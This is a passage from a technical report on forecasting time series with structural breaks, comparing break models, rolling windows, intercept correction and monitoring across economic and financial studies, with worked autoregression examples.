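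Bauwens and colleagues scored the forecasts in two ways. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSFE and measures only the accuracy of the point forecast. The predictive likelihood is the probability density the model had assigned to the value that occurred, so it depends on how well the model estimated the range of uncertainty as well as the central value.

The next table counts the series for which each type of method came first.

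| Measure | Data and horizon | Break models | Rolling windows | Recursive | Trend model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Quarterly, one quarter | 33 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| RMSE | Quarterly, one year | 31 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| RMSE | Monthly, one month | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| RMSE | Monthly, one year | 14 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood | Quarterly, one quarter | 8 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| Likelihood | Quarterly, one year | 7 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
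| Likelihood | Monthly, one month | 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Likelihood | Monthly, one year | 0 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

A break model usually had the lowest RMSE, but break models also outnumbered the others. Ten of the 17 models for quarterly data were break models, so if every model had been equally good, a break model would have come first for about 23 of the 39 series. Their 33 and 31 wins are well above that. For the monthly series, ten of the 19 models were break models, and their 14 wins out of 21 are not far above the 11 expected by chance.

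The margins were small. On average, the best break model's RMSE was 1.3% lower than the best simple method's one quarter ahead, and 1.9% lower a year ahead. For monthly data, the averages were 0.7% and 0.9%. These figures overstate the break models' advantage, because they compare the best of ten break models with the best of seven or nine simple methods, all picked after the results were known. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to choose a model without that information.

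### Are the differences statistically reliable?

Bauwens and colleagues report that none of these average differences is significant, but their accepted manuscript uses the wrong divisor. For the RMSE one quarter ahead, they divide the average difference of −1.34% by 1.69, the standard deviation of the 39 individual differences, which gives a t-ratio of −0.79. They should have divided by the standard error of the average, which is √39 times smaller. That gives a t-ratio of about −4.9, far beyond the usual threshold of 1.96.

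The corrected calculation does not settle the matter in favour of break models. It treats the 39 series as independent, although many of them rise and fall together, and it does not adjust for the advantage of having more models to choose from. The same correction would also make the average difference in predictive likelihood significant, and that difference favours the simple methods.

Bauwens and colleagues estimated the models by Bayesian methods, which require a prior distribution for the parameters. When they tried tighter and looser priors in two of the one-lag break models, the average RMSE for quarterly series changed by up to 2.2%, slightly more than the break models' average advantage.

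### Where break models helped

The largest gains were for year-ahead forecasts of interest rates, prices and wages. The best break model lowered the RMSE by 11.4% for the yield on top-rated corporate bonds, 8.1% for inflation measured by the GDP deflator, 7.8% for growth in hourly earnings, 6.9% for consumer price inflation and 5.8% for the federal funds rate. An 11.4% reduction in RMSE is equivalent to a reduction of about 21% in MSFE. The year-ahead gain was only 0.6% for GDP growth and practically zero for stock prices.

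The result for corporate bonds did not hold in the monthly data, where the trend model was best a year ahead and the best break model's RMSE was 4.8% higher. For consumer prices and the federal funds rate, break models were more accurate a year ahead in both the quarterly and the monthly data.

No break model was best for every series. One quarter ahead, the Giordani and Kohn model came first for 12 series, the time-varying parameter model for ten, the Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann model for eight, and the Koop and Potter model for three. But forecasts from one version of the Giordani and Kohn model were far off for several series, including the GDP deflator and consumer credit. Bauwens and colleagues considered the other break models more useful on average, and recommended building a model for each series instead of automatically applying one to all.

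The models also found different breaks. In six quarterly series, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model found no break where Koop and Potter's found at least one, and the reverse happened in two. In the monthly series, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model typically found three breaks, while Koop and Potter's typically found one break with one lag and no breaks with four lags. A good forecast from a break model is therefore weak evidence that the model found the right break dates.

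### Why the predictive likelihood reversed the ranking

Rolling windows did far better when the score accounted for the range of uncertainty. For quarterly series, the most successful was usually a one-lag model estimated on only the latest five years of data. In the monthly data, break models had the highest likelihood for just one series when forecasting one month ahead and for none when forecasting one year ahead.

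The point forecasts of the two groups were about equally accurate, so Bauwens and colleagues attribute at least part of the reversal to differences in the width of the predicted ranges. The noise variance changed more than any other parameter at the breaks they found, and a five-year window soon excludes data with the old variance. Their break models also let the variance change, but they allow for new breaks between the forecast and the outcome. This widens the predicted range, perhaps by too much. Consistent with this, the break models' average shortfall in likelihood grew with the horizon, from 3.5% to 6.5% in quarterly data and from 5.9% to 16.3% in monthly data.

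Recursive estimation, the only method that ignored breaks completely, came first for eight to ten of the 39 quarterly series by likelihood and for three or four by RMSE. It accounted for two of the 17 models, so by chance it would have come first for between four and five series on average. The main tables do not compare recursive estimation directly with each break model, so they do not show how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by always using it.

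The pattern was similar for Bauwens and colleagues' forecasts from 2007 onwards. Break models had the lower RMSE for 74% of quarterly series one quarter ahead and 59% a year ahead, while the simpler methods had the higher likelihood for 63% of series at both horizons. This period has only 19 quarters, most of them during or soon after the financial crisis.

### Recent evidence from economic series

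More recent work has focused on choosing or weighting past data. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, allow the most useful data to come from any part of the past. In one version, they weight recession and expansion months differently, using the official US recession dates, and also discount older data. If the expansion weight is 0.2, for example, the recession weight is 0.8, so a month from a past recession counts four times as much as an expansion month of the same age.

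The forecaster chooses the weights by cross-validation, using squared forecast errors. The benchmark is ordinary full-sample estimation, which ignores breaks. Artemova and colleagues prove that, in a long sample, their estimates approach the ordinary ones if the model is correctly specified, so a forecaster using the method does not have to discount data that are still useful.

They found that giving more weight to earlier recessions improved forecasts of US industrial production during the 2008–09 recession, and they report similar findings for other macroeconomic series. They describe the gains as substantial and often statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for recessions, when an autoregression fitted mostly to expansions is likely to forecast badly. It also counts against simply discarding old data, since the useful observations may be decades old. A similar method by Dendramis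 and colleagues, which gives more weight to past periods that resemble the present, had produced only small gains over a first-order autoregression for macroeconomic series.

*Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) presents a method for forecasting with many variables at once and tests whether its performance against a first-order autoregression depends on the estimation window. Rolling and expanding windows led to identical conclusions before the pandemic and broadly similar ones afterwards, for both squared and absolute errors. This doesn't show that the two windows were equally accurate, because each comparison is between methods that use the same type of window.

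Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows*, simulated several kinds of break in inflation and compared rolling windows of fixed and varying length. Varying the length helped little if inflation either kept returning to a stable mean throughout or never did. Because they used a conventional rolling window as the benchmark, their results are evidence about the value of adapting the window and only indirect evidence about the value of ignoring breaks.

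### Recent evidence from financial risk

Recent evidence against ignoring change is clearer for financial risk. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang forecast two measures of risk for the S&P 500 index. Value at Risk is a loss the index should exceed on only a small share of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Both depend heavily on the variance of returns, so a change in variance can make forecasts of them badly wrong even when it would hardly affect a point forecast.

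Their method searches for the longest window that is still consistent with recent data. The forecaster fits the risk measures to a long window and scores them on each shorter, more recent window. If they score much worse than measures fitted to that shorter window, the forecaster rejects the long window. The forecaster sets the threshold for "much worse" by repeatedly resampling the recent data to see how large a gap chance would produce.

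The table gives each method's average loss, in percent, on a single score for both risk measures. Lower is better. The older adaptive method follows the same principle but uses a threshold fixed by a formula.

| Period | Full window | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | Older adaptive method | New adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to October 2025 | 2.445 | 2.357 | 2.412 | 2.417 | 2.315 | 2.264 |
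| 2008 financial crisis | 4.178 | 3.663 | 3.832 | 4.041 | 3.185 | 3.251 |
| Pandemic | 4.141 | 4.175 | 4.106 | 4.222 | 3.875 | 4.050 |
| 2025 tariff episode | 2.329 | 2.389 | 2.404 | 2.302 | 2.386 | 2.312 |

Over the whole period, the full window had the highest loss of the six methods, and the new adaptive method's loss was 7.4% lower. During the financial crisis, the new method's loss was 22% lower than the full window's. If the crisis is dated from July 2007 to December 2009, as in the study's plots, it accounts for roughly two thirds of the new method's total advantage.

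The full window was at a particular disadvantage in 2008 because the data begin in January 2005, so it covered only about three years, most of them calm. By 2020 it included the financial crisis, which may be why it did slightly better than the 250-day window during the pandemic. In the tariff episode it beat both the 250-day and the 500-day windows. A longer history could have made the full window more competitive in 2008 too.

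Li and colleagues report average losses for a single stock index and do not test whether the differences are significant. Still, the gap in 2008 was so large that it is hard to recommend an equal-weighted full sample for this purpose, especially as the simple 250-day window also had a much lower loss that year.

### Machine-learning and pretrained models

Pretrained forecasting models complicate the idea of ignoring a break. Developers train them on large collections of other series, and the forecaster then supplies the history of a new series without re-estimating anything. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) tested three of these models, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on one macroeconomic series with little data and structural breaks. The models matched or outperformed classical models in both stable and volatile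 conditions. Their accuracy fell during rapid shocks but recovered faster than the classical models' accuracy did. It is hard to know from one series how general these results are.

In a controlled experiment, *SynForecast* (2026) isolates the effect of how much history a method uses, though the series are artificial. It forecasts 300 monthly series with and without a large shift in level, equal to three times their typical standard deviation, and measures the change in scaled absolute error over the last 18 months.

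AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, fits its model to the whole history but can still adapt quickly because it gives old data less weight. It lost little accuracy if the shift came at least six months before the forecasts began. NHITS, a neural network that forecasts from only the latest 18 months, did badly when the shift fell within those months but was almost unaffected by earlier shifts. When the shift came six months before the forecasts began, AutoETS did far better than NHITS.

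## When does ignoring a break do serious damage?

The simulated breaks in *SynForecast* changed the level of a series, and breaks of this kind are the most dangerous to ignore. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that these changes in level, called location shifts, are the main cause of forecast failure. They use "forecast failure" to mean a run of forecasts much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest.

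Other faults in a model usually do less harm than a location shift. If the forecaster leaves out a relevant predictor whose mean is stable, the intercept absorbs its average effect. The forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but about as accurate as the model's past fit. If the slopes change while the long-run mean stays the same, the errors become larger but still average about zero. After a location shift, the errors tend to keep the same sign until the forecaster changes the model or its parameters.

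Stock and Watson's tests suggested that intercept shifts were not a major feature of their 76 monthly series. But even if location shifts are rare, they could cause most of the worst forecasts.

### An autoregression whose mean shifts

Take the AR(1) from the start of the report, with an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.5 and a long-run mean of 2, and let the noise variance be 1. The intercept then rises to 3, which raises the long-run mean to 6. If μ is the old mean, μ* the new one and β the slope, a forecaster who keeps the old parameters predicts

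μ + β(yₜ − μ)

while the series now follows

yₜ₊₁ = μ* + β(yₜ − μ*) + uₜ₊₁

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

forecast error = (1 − β)(μ* − μ) + uₜ₊₁

The latest observation cancels out of the forecast error, so the average error is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in every period. Without noise, the series would rise from 2 to 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.75, and the forecasts for those periods would be 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Each forecast is halfway between the latest observation and the old mean. The MSFE is 1 + 2² = 5, compared with 1 for a forecaster who knows the new parameters.

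The average error grows with the forecast horizon. For a forecast h periods ahead, it is (1 − βʰ)(μ* − μ), which is 3 for two periods and approaches the full shift of 4 as h increases. One-step comparisons, like Pesaran and Timmermann's for persistent autoregressions, can therefore make ignoring a location shift look safe.

Re-estimation reduces the damage, though slowly at first. One or two periods after the shift, it has hardly changed the parameters, and the MSFE is still close to 5. Suppose the forecaster later fits the model to 80 observations from before the shift and 20 from after it. The two levels make the series look more persistent than it is, so the estimated slope rises to about 0.8. The forecasts stay closer to the latest observation, and the MSFE falls to roughly 1.4. A model fitted to only the 20 new observations does better, with an MSFE of about 1.1.

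### Intercept correction and differencing

A forecaster can adapt faster without estimating when the break occurred. One way is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the last forecast was 2 too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 2.

Differencing means applying the model to changes in the series, so that the intercept cancels out. In the AR(1), the forecast becomes

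yₜ + β(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

This gives the same forecast as adding the old model's latest error to its forecast. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that the equivalence also holds for systems of several variables. An even simpler method is to predict no change from the latest value. Clements and Hendry explain that such crude forecasts can do well because the latest observation comes from the current process, so it already reflects every past break and every predictor the forecaster has left out.

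The latest observation also contains noise, so the error of the corrected forecast is uₜ₊₁ − uₜ, which has twice the variance of the noise alone. Averaging several recent errors reduces the added variance but slows the adjustment. The next table shows the MSFEs in the example, assuming that the forecaster does not re-estimate the model.

| Forecast | No shift | First period of new mean | Second | Third | Fourth | Much later |
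|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Old model plus latest error | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus average of last four errors | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| No change from latest value | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.33 |

None of the methods helps in the first period, because the forecaster has not yet seen the shift. After that, adding the latest error lowers the MSFE only if the old model's average error exceeds one standard deviation of the noise. The long-run mean must therefore move by more than two standard deviations if the slope is 0.5, and by more than ten if it is 0.9, so a forecaster looking one period ahead should rarely make a full correction to a very persistent series. Averaging the latest four errors instead halves these thresholds once all four come from after the shift.

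### Output and unemployment in the Great Recession

Castle, Clements and Hendry compared these methods on UK data. They estimated the GDP models on data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011. For unemployment, they used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series from their joint past values.

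| Model | Plain model | With indicators for past breaks and outliers | Plain model, corrected | With indicators, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, autoregression | 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| GDP growth, VAR | 2.04 | 2.62 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Unemployment, VAR | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

The plain autoregression overpredicted GDP growth by 1.1 points on average. Intercept correction cut the average error to 0.1 points and the MSFE by about 65%. Correction or differencing also helped in every other GDP comparison, including those for quarterly growth.

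Modelling the older breaks was much less reliable. It improved the autoregression's forecasts of annual growth but worsened its forecasts of quarterly growth and both sets of VAR forecasts. During the recession, responding to the latest errors was more useful than modelling breaks from previous decades.

For unemployment, correction made the forecasts worse. Castle and colleagues relate unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and real growth, and this relationship held through the recession. Because there was no location shift, the correction mostly added noise. In the version with indicators, it doubled the MSFE, the same increase as in the AR(1) example with no shift. The no-change forecast and similar methods did better than the models in 1944–49, when unemployment had a location shift.

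These comparisons cover only 14 forecasts of GDP and six of unemployment, and they use revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time. The contrast fits the theory, but the exact size of the gains and losses could easily have been different.

### When the predictors shift

Many forecasting models use predictors whose future values are unknown. A shift in a predictor's mean will seriously damage the forecast if the forecaster expects the predictor to stay near its old mean, even when the relationship between predictor and target is stable. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, simulated this problem with many candidate predictors, only some of which affected the target. They used significance tests to choose the predictors and tried several ways of forecasting them.

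The table shows the mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) in one case where the relevant predictors shifted. The autoregression's MSFE was about 1.2 when no shift affected the target.

| How the forecaster predicts the target | Forecast made just before the shift | First forecast after it | A later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for the target, no other predictors | 54.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 |
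| Predictors set to their past averages | 54.5 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
| Predictors forecast by autoregressions | 54.5 | 18.3 | 3.0 |
| Predictors kept at their latest values | 54.6 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| True future values of the predictors (not feasible in practice) | 16.4 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Before the shift, all the feasible methods did equally badly. One period later, setting the predictors to their past averages gave an MSFE more than five times as high as keeping them at their latest values. The averages included very little data from after the shift, so the forecaster still expected the predictors to return to their old means.

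The best method also depended on which predictors had shifted. For forecasts made after the break, Castle and colleagues divided each method's MSFE by that of an autoregression for the target, across all their designs. Keeping the predictors at their latest values gave an average ratio of 0.70 when all of them shifted, but 1.78 when only the irrelevant ones did. In the second case the target had not moved, but the model included some irrelevant predictors with small estimated coefficients, and the shift magnified the effect of those estimation errors on the forecast. It was safer to average a no-change forecast of the target with the forecast from the model that used autoregressions for the predictors. That gave ratios of 0.73 when all the predictors shifted, 1.13 when only the irrelevant ones did, and 0.96 when nothing shifted.

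Castle and colleagues also asked when a predictor is worth including. Without shifts, including it lowers the MSFE if its true coefficient is larger than about one standard error, which is similar to the threshold for modelling a break with a known date. They found that this rule still held approximately after location shifts. They also found that it corresponds to a significance level of about 16%, much looser than the usual 5%. But how the forecaster handled the shift usually mattered far more than which predictors the model contained.

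### Breaks just before the forecast

Soon after a break, even a forecaster who knows its date has too little data to estimate the new parameters well. Suppose the mean in the running example shifts by one standard deviation of the noise. With one observation after the shift, the full-sample and post-break forecasts both have an MSFE of about 2. With five, the MSFE falls to 1.20 for the post-break forecast but only to 1.90 for the full-sample forecast. Ordinary break tests cannot detect a break this recent because they skip the end of the sample.

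A forecaster could instead test for a break every time a new observation arrives, but with ordinary critical values, false alarms accumulate. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Monitoring procedures use stricter thresholds to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, combined monitoring with a gradual change of model:

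1. Forecast from the full sample, and keep a running total of the one-step forecast errors (a CUSUM test).
2. If the total crosses the threshold, assume that the break happened on that date.
3. Keep using the full sample for a few more periods, until there are enough new observations to estimate a second model.
4. Blend the two forecasts over the next 20 or 60 periods, with the weight on the new model rising steadily.
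5. After that, use only the new model.

They compared this with simpler methods in 500 simulated samples for each case. Each sample was an AR(1) series with a break at observation 110, and they made one-step forecasts from observation 100 to 150. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to the full-sample forecast when the slope is zero, so a change in the intercept moves the mean by the same amount.

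| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.2 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window, 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window, 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average across all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, 5% decay | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
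| Average of exponential weights, 10% to 30% decay | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Monitoring was safe but improved forecasts little. The test takes time to detect a break, and the forecaster then still gives the full sample a lot of weight. Even if the test had detected the break immediately, the 20-period blend would not have ended until around observation 135. A faster transition might have done better after large shifts, but it would have made false alarms more harmful. Averaging across windows improved forecasts much more than monitoring did, and it raised the error by only 1% when there was no break.

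Ignoring breaks did the most damage when shifts kept occurring and accumulated. In one set of simulations, the mean moved every second period on average, by a random amount of up to one noise standard deviation in either direction. The average of fast exponential weights reduced the root mean squared error by 87% relative to the full-sample forecast. When shifts of the same size came every 100 periods on average, the best method reduced it by 15%.

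### Results for UK and US series

Eklund and colleagues also forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series one quarter ahead, using first-order autoregressions. Their benchmark was a model re-estimated on all the data so far, so the results measure how much accuracy forecasters lose by ignoring breaks. The first three rows of the table show average root mean squared errors relative to that benchmark.

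| | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 40-quarter blend | 0.978 | 0.972 | 1.011 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Rolling window, 40 quarters | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.033 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| Average across all windows | 0.918 | 0.903 | 1.032 | 0.987 | 0.952 |
| Series in which averaging was significantly better | 17 | 22 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Series in which averaging was significantly worse | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

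In the UK, averaging across windows reduced the error by 8% to 10% on average. The median reduction was only about 5%, since a few series with very large improvements raised the average. At best, the error from averaging was less than 5% of the full-sample forecast's, and at worst it was 30% higher. Here too, ignoring a break could increase the error much more than allowing for one that didn't matter.

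In the US from 1975 to 1986, using the full sample was generally better, and averaging did not significantly improve any of the forecasts. Tests on the complete data found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, which probably explains much of the difference between the countries. The difference in breaks can't explain why averaging did so much better in the US after 1998 than before 1986. A forecaster who chose a method in 1997 based on its past performance on US data would have had little reason to expect the later improvement.

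### Breaks after the forecast

The theory of window selection assumes that no new break will occur before the date being forecast, which can be implausible at long horizons. If a series has a 5% chance of breaking each quarter, the chance of at least one break in the next five years is 64%.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model assumes that the parameters of all regimes come from one distribution. It can so use the spread between past regimes to estimate how far the parameters might move at the next break, and the lengths of those regimes to estimate how soon the break might come. The forecast averages over the possibilities that the current regime continues and that new regimes begin.

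Suppose a series has a current mean of 6, a noise variance of 1 and a 5% chance of a break each quarter. The means of past regimes average 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and the forecaster expects future regimes to be similar.

| Horizon | Chance that the current regime survives | Forecast | Standard deviation of the outcome around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 95% | 5.9 | 1.2 |
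| 20 quarters | 36% | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Allowing for a break hardly changes the forecast one quarter ahead, but five years ahead it moves the forecast most of the way back to the average of past regimes and doubles the range of uncertainty. A forecaster who assumed no break would predict 6 at both horizons, with a standard deviation of 1.

The example assumes that the distribution of regimes is known. A real series may have had only three or four regimes, which is little evidence of how large the next break will be, so the results can depend heavily on the forecaster's prior assumptions. The next break may also be unlike any previous one. Bauwens and colleagues' results suggest that such models can overstate the uncertainty.

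Xu and Perron try to make the random shifts in their model more predictable. If upward and downward jumps are equally likely, the best forecast of a parameter is its current value, and allowing for future breaks mainly widens the forecast range. They therefore let the probability of a jump depend on other variables that the forecaster can predict, and they model the parameters as tending to return towards an average level. They report substantial gains in accuracy in two applications.

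Such methods need some regularity in when breaks happen or in the values the parameters take afterwards. Castle, Clements and Hendry point out that a forecaster must also have the relevant information before the break and a model that uses it. News of legislation or a war might provide a warning that ordinary economic data do not. They note that even after a break has begun, modelling its progress has done little better than the simple corrections, because the forecaster has to estimate the shape of the change from very few observations.

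### The pandemic: a lasting break or a burst of extreme observations?

The 2020 lockdowns caused enormous falls in output, followed by large partial recoveries. A forecaster in the middle of such an episode has to judge whether the parameters have changed permanently or the series has had a few extreme observations. The right response in one case is very damaging to forecasts in the other.

Suppose a series has a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1 for its first 96 observations, and observations 97 and 98 are both about −20. The table shows three possible forecasts of observation 99 and their errors, excluding noise.

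| Forecast | Error if the series returns to its old mean | Error if the fall is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 98 observations | 0.4 too low | 19.6 too high |
| Average without the two extreme observations | None | 20 too high |
| Average of the two extreme observations only | 20 too low | None |

Forecasters cannot tell which case applies from the data up to observation 98. Similarly, Castle and colleagues point out in their 2016 review that a single unusual observation looks the same whether it comes from a break or a measurement error, but the two require opposite corrections. In 2020, forecasters at least knew the immediate cause and could use information about when governments planned to lift restrictions.

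Extreme observations can also distort a model after the episode ends. Suppose the series does return to 0, and its true slope in an autoregression is zero. With 100 observations, the two extreme ones raise the estimated slope to about 0.44, because least squares gives large deviations heavy weight. Leaving them out brings the estimate back to about zero, but also reduces the estimated standard deviation of the series from about 3 to 1. The predicted range is then too narrow if another such episode is possible.

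Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, give an example in which ignoring the pandemic shifts worked better than modelling them. They fitted a first-order autoregression to the logarithm of monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, then made one-step forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022. In a second version, they used strict statistical tests to select indicators for three exceptional months and four level shifts, and added these to the model.

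The plain model fitted 2020 very badly but forecast well. Adding indicators made it fit the past almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 0.2%, but made its forecasts far worse.

Castle and colleagues explain the plain model's success by noting that unmodelled shifts push its estimated slope towards 1, which keeps its forecasts close to the latest value instead of returning them to an outdated mean. The version with indicators allowed the level of GDP to shift but assumed a constant slope. If the lockdowns also changed how quickly output moved from one month to the next, that model would have treated the whole change as a shift in level and forecast a return to the wrong level. Overfitting may also have worsened its forecasts, since it had seven indicators and only 24 months of data.

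Their remedy is to test whether the slope changed on the same dates as the level. They first search for shifts in level, then multiply the indicator for each shift by the previous value of the series and keep the products that improve the model. In their analysis, this could markedly improve forecasts when a change in the slope had caused the shift in the mean.

The UK example covers one series over 18 months of recovery, and the plain model did well because its estimated slope had moved close to 1. A forecaster who ignored the same shifts but used the average of past GDP as the forecast would not have had that protection.
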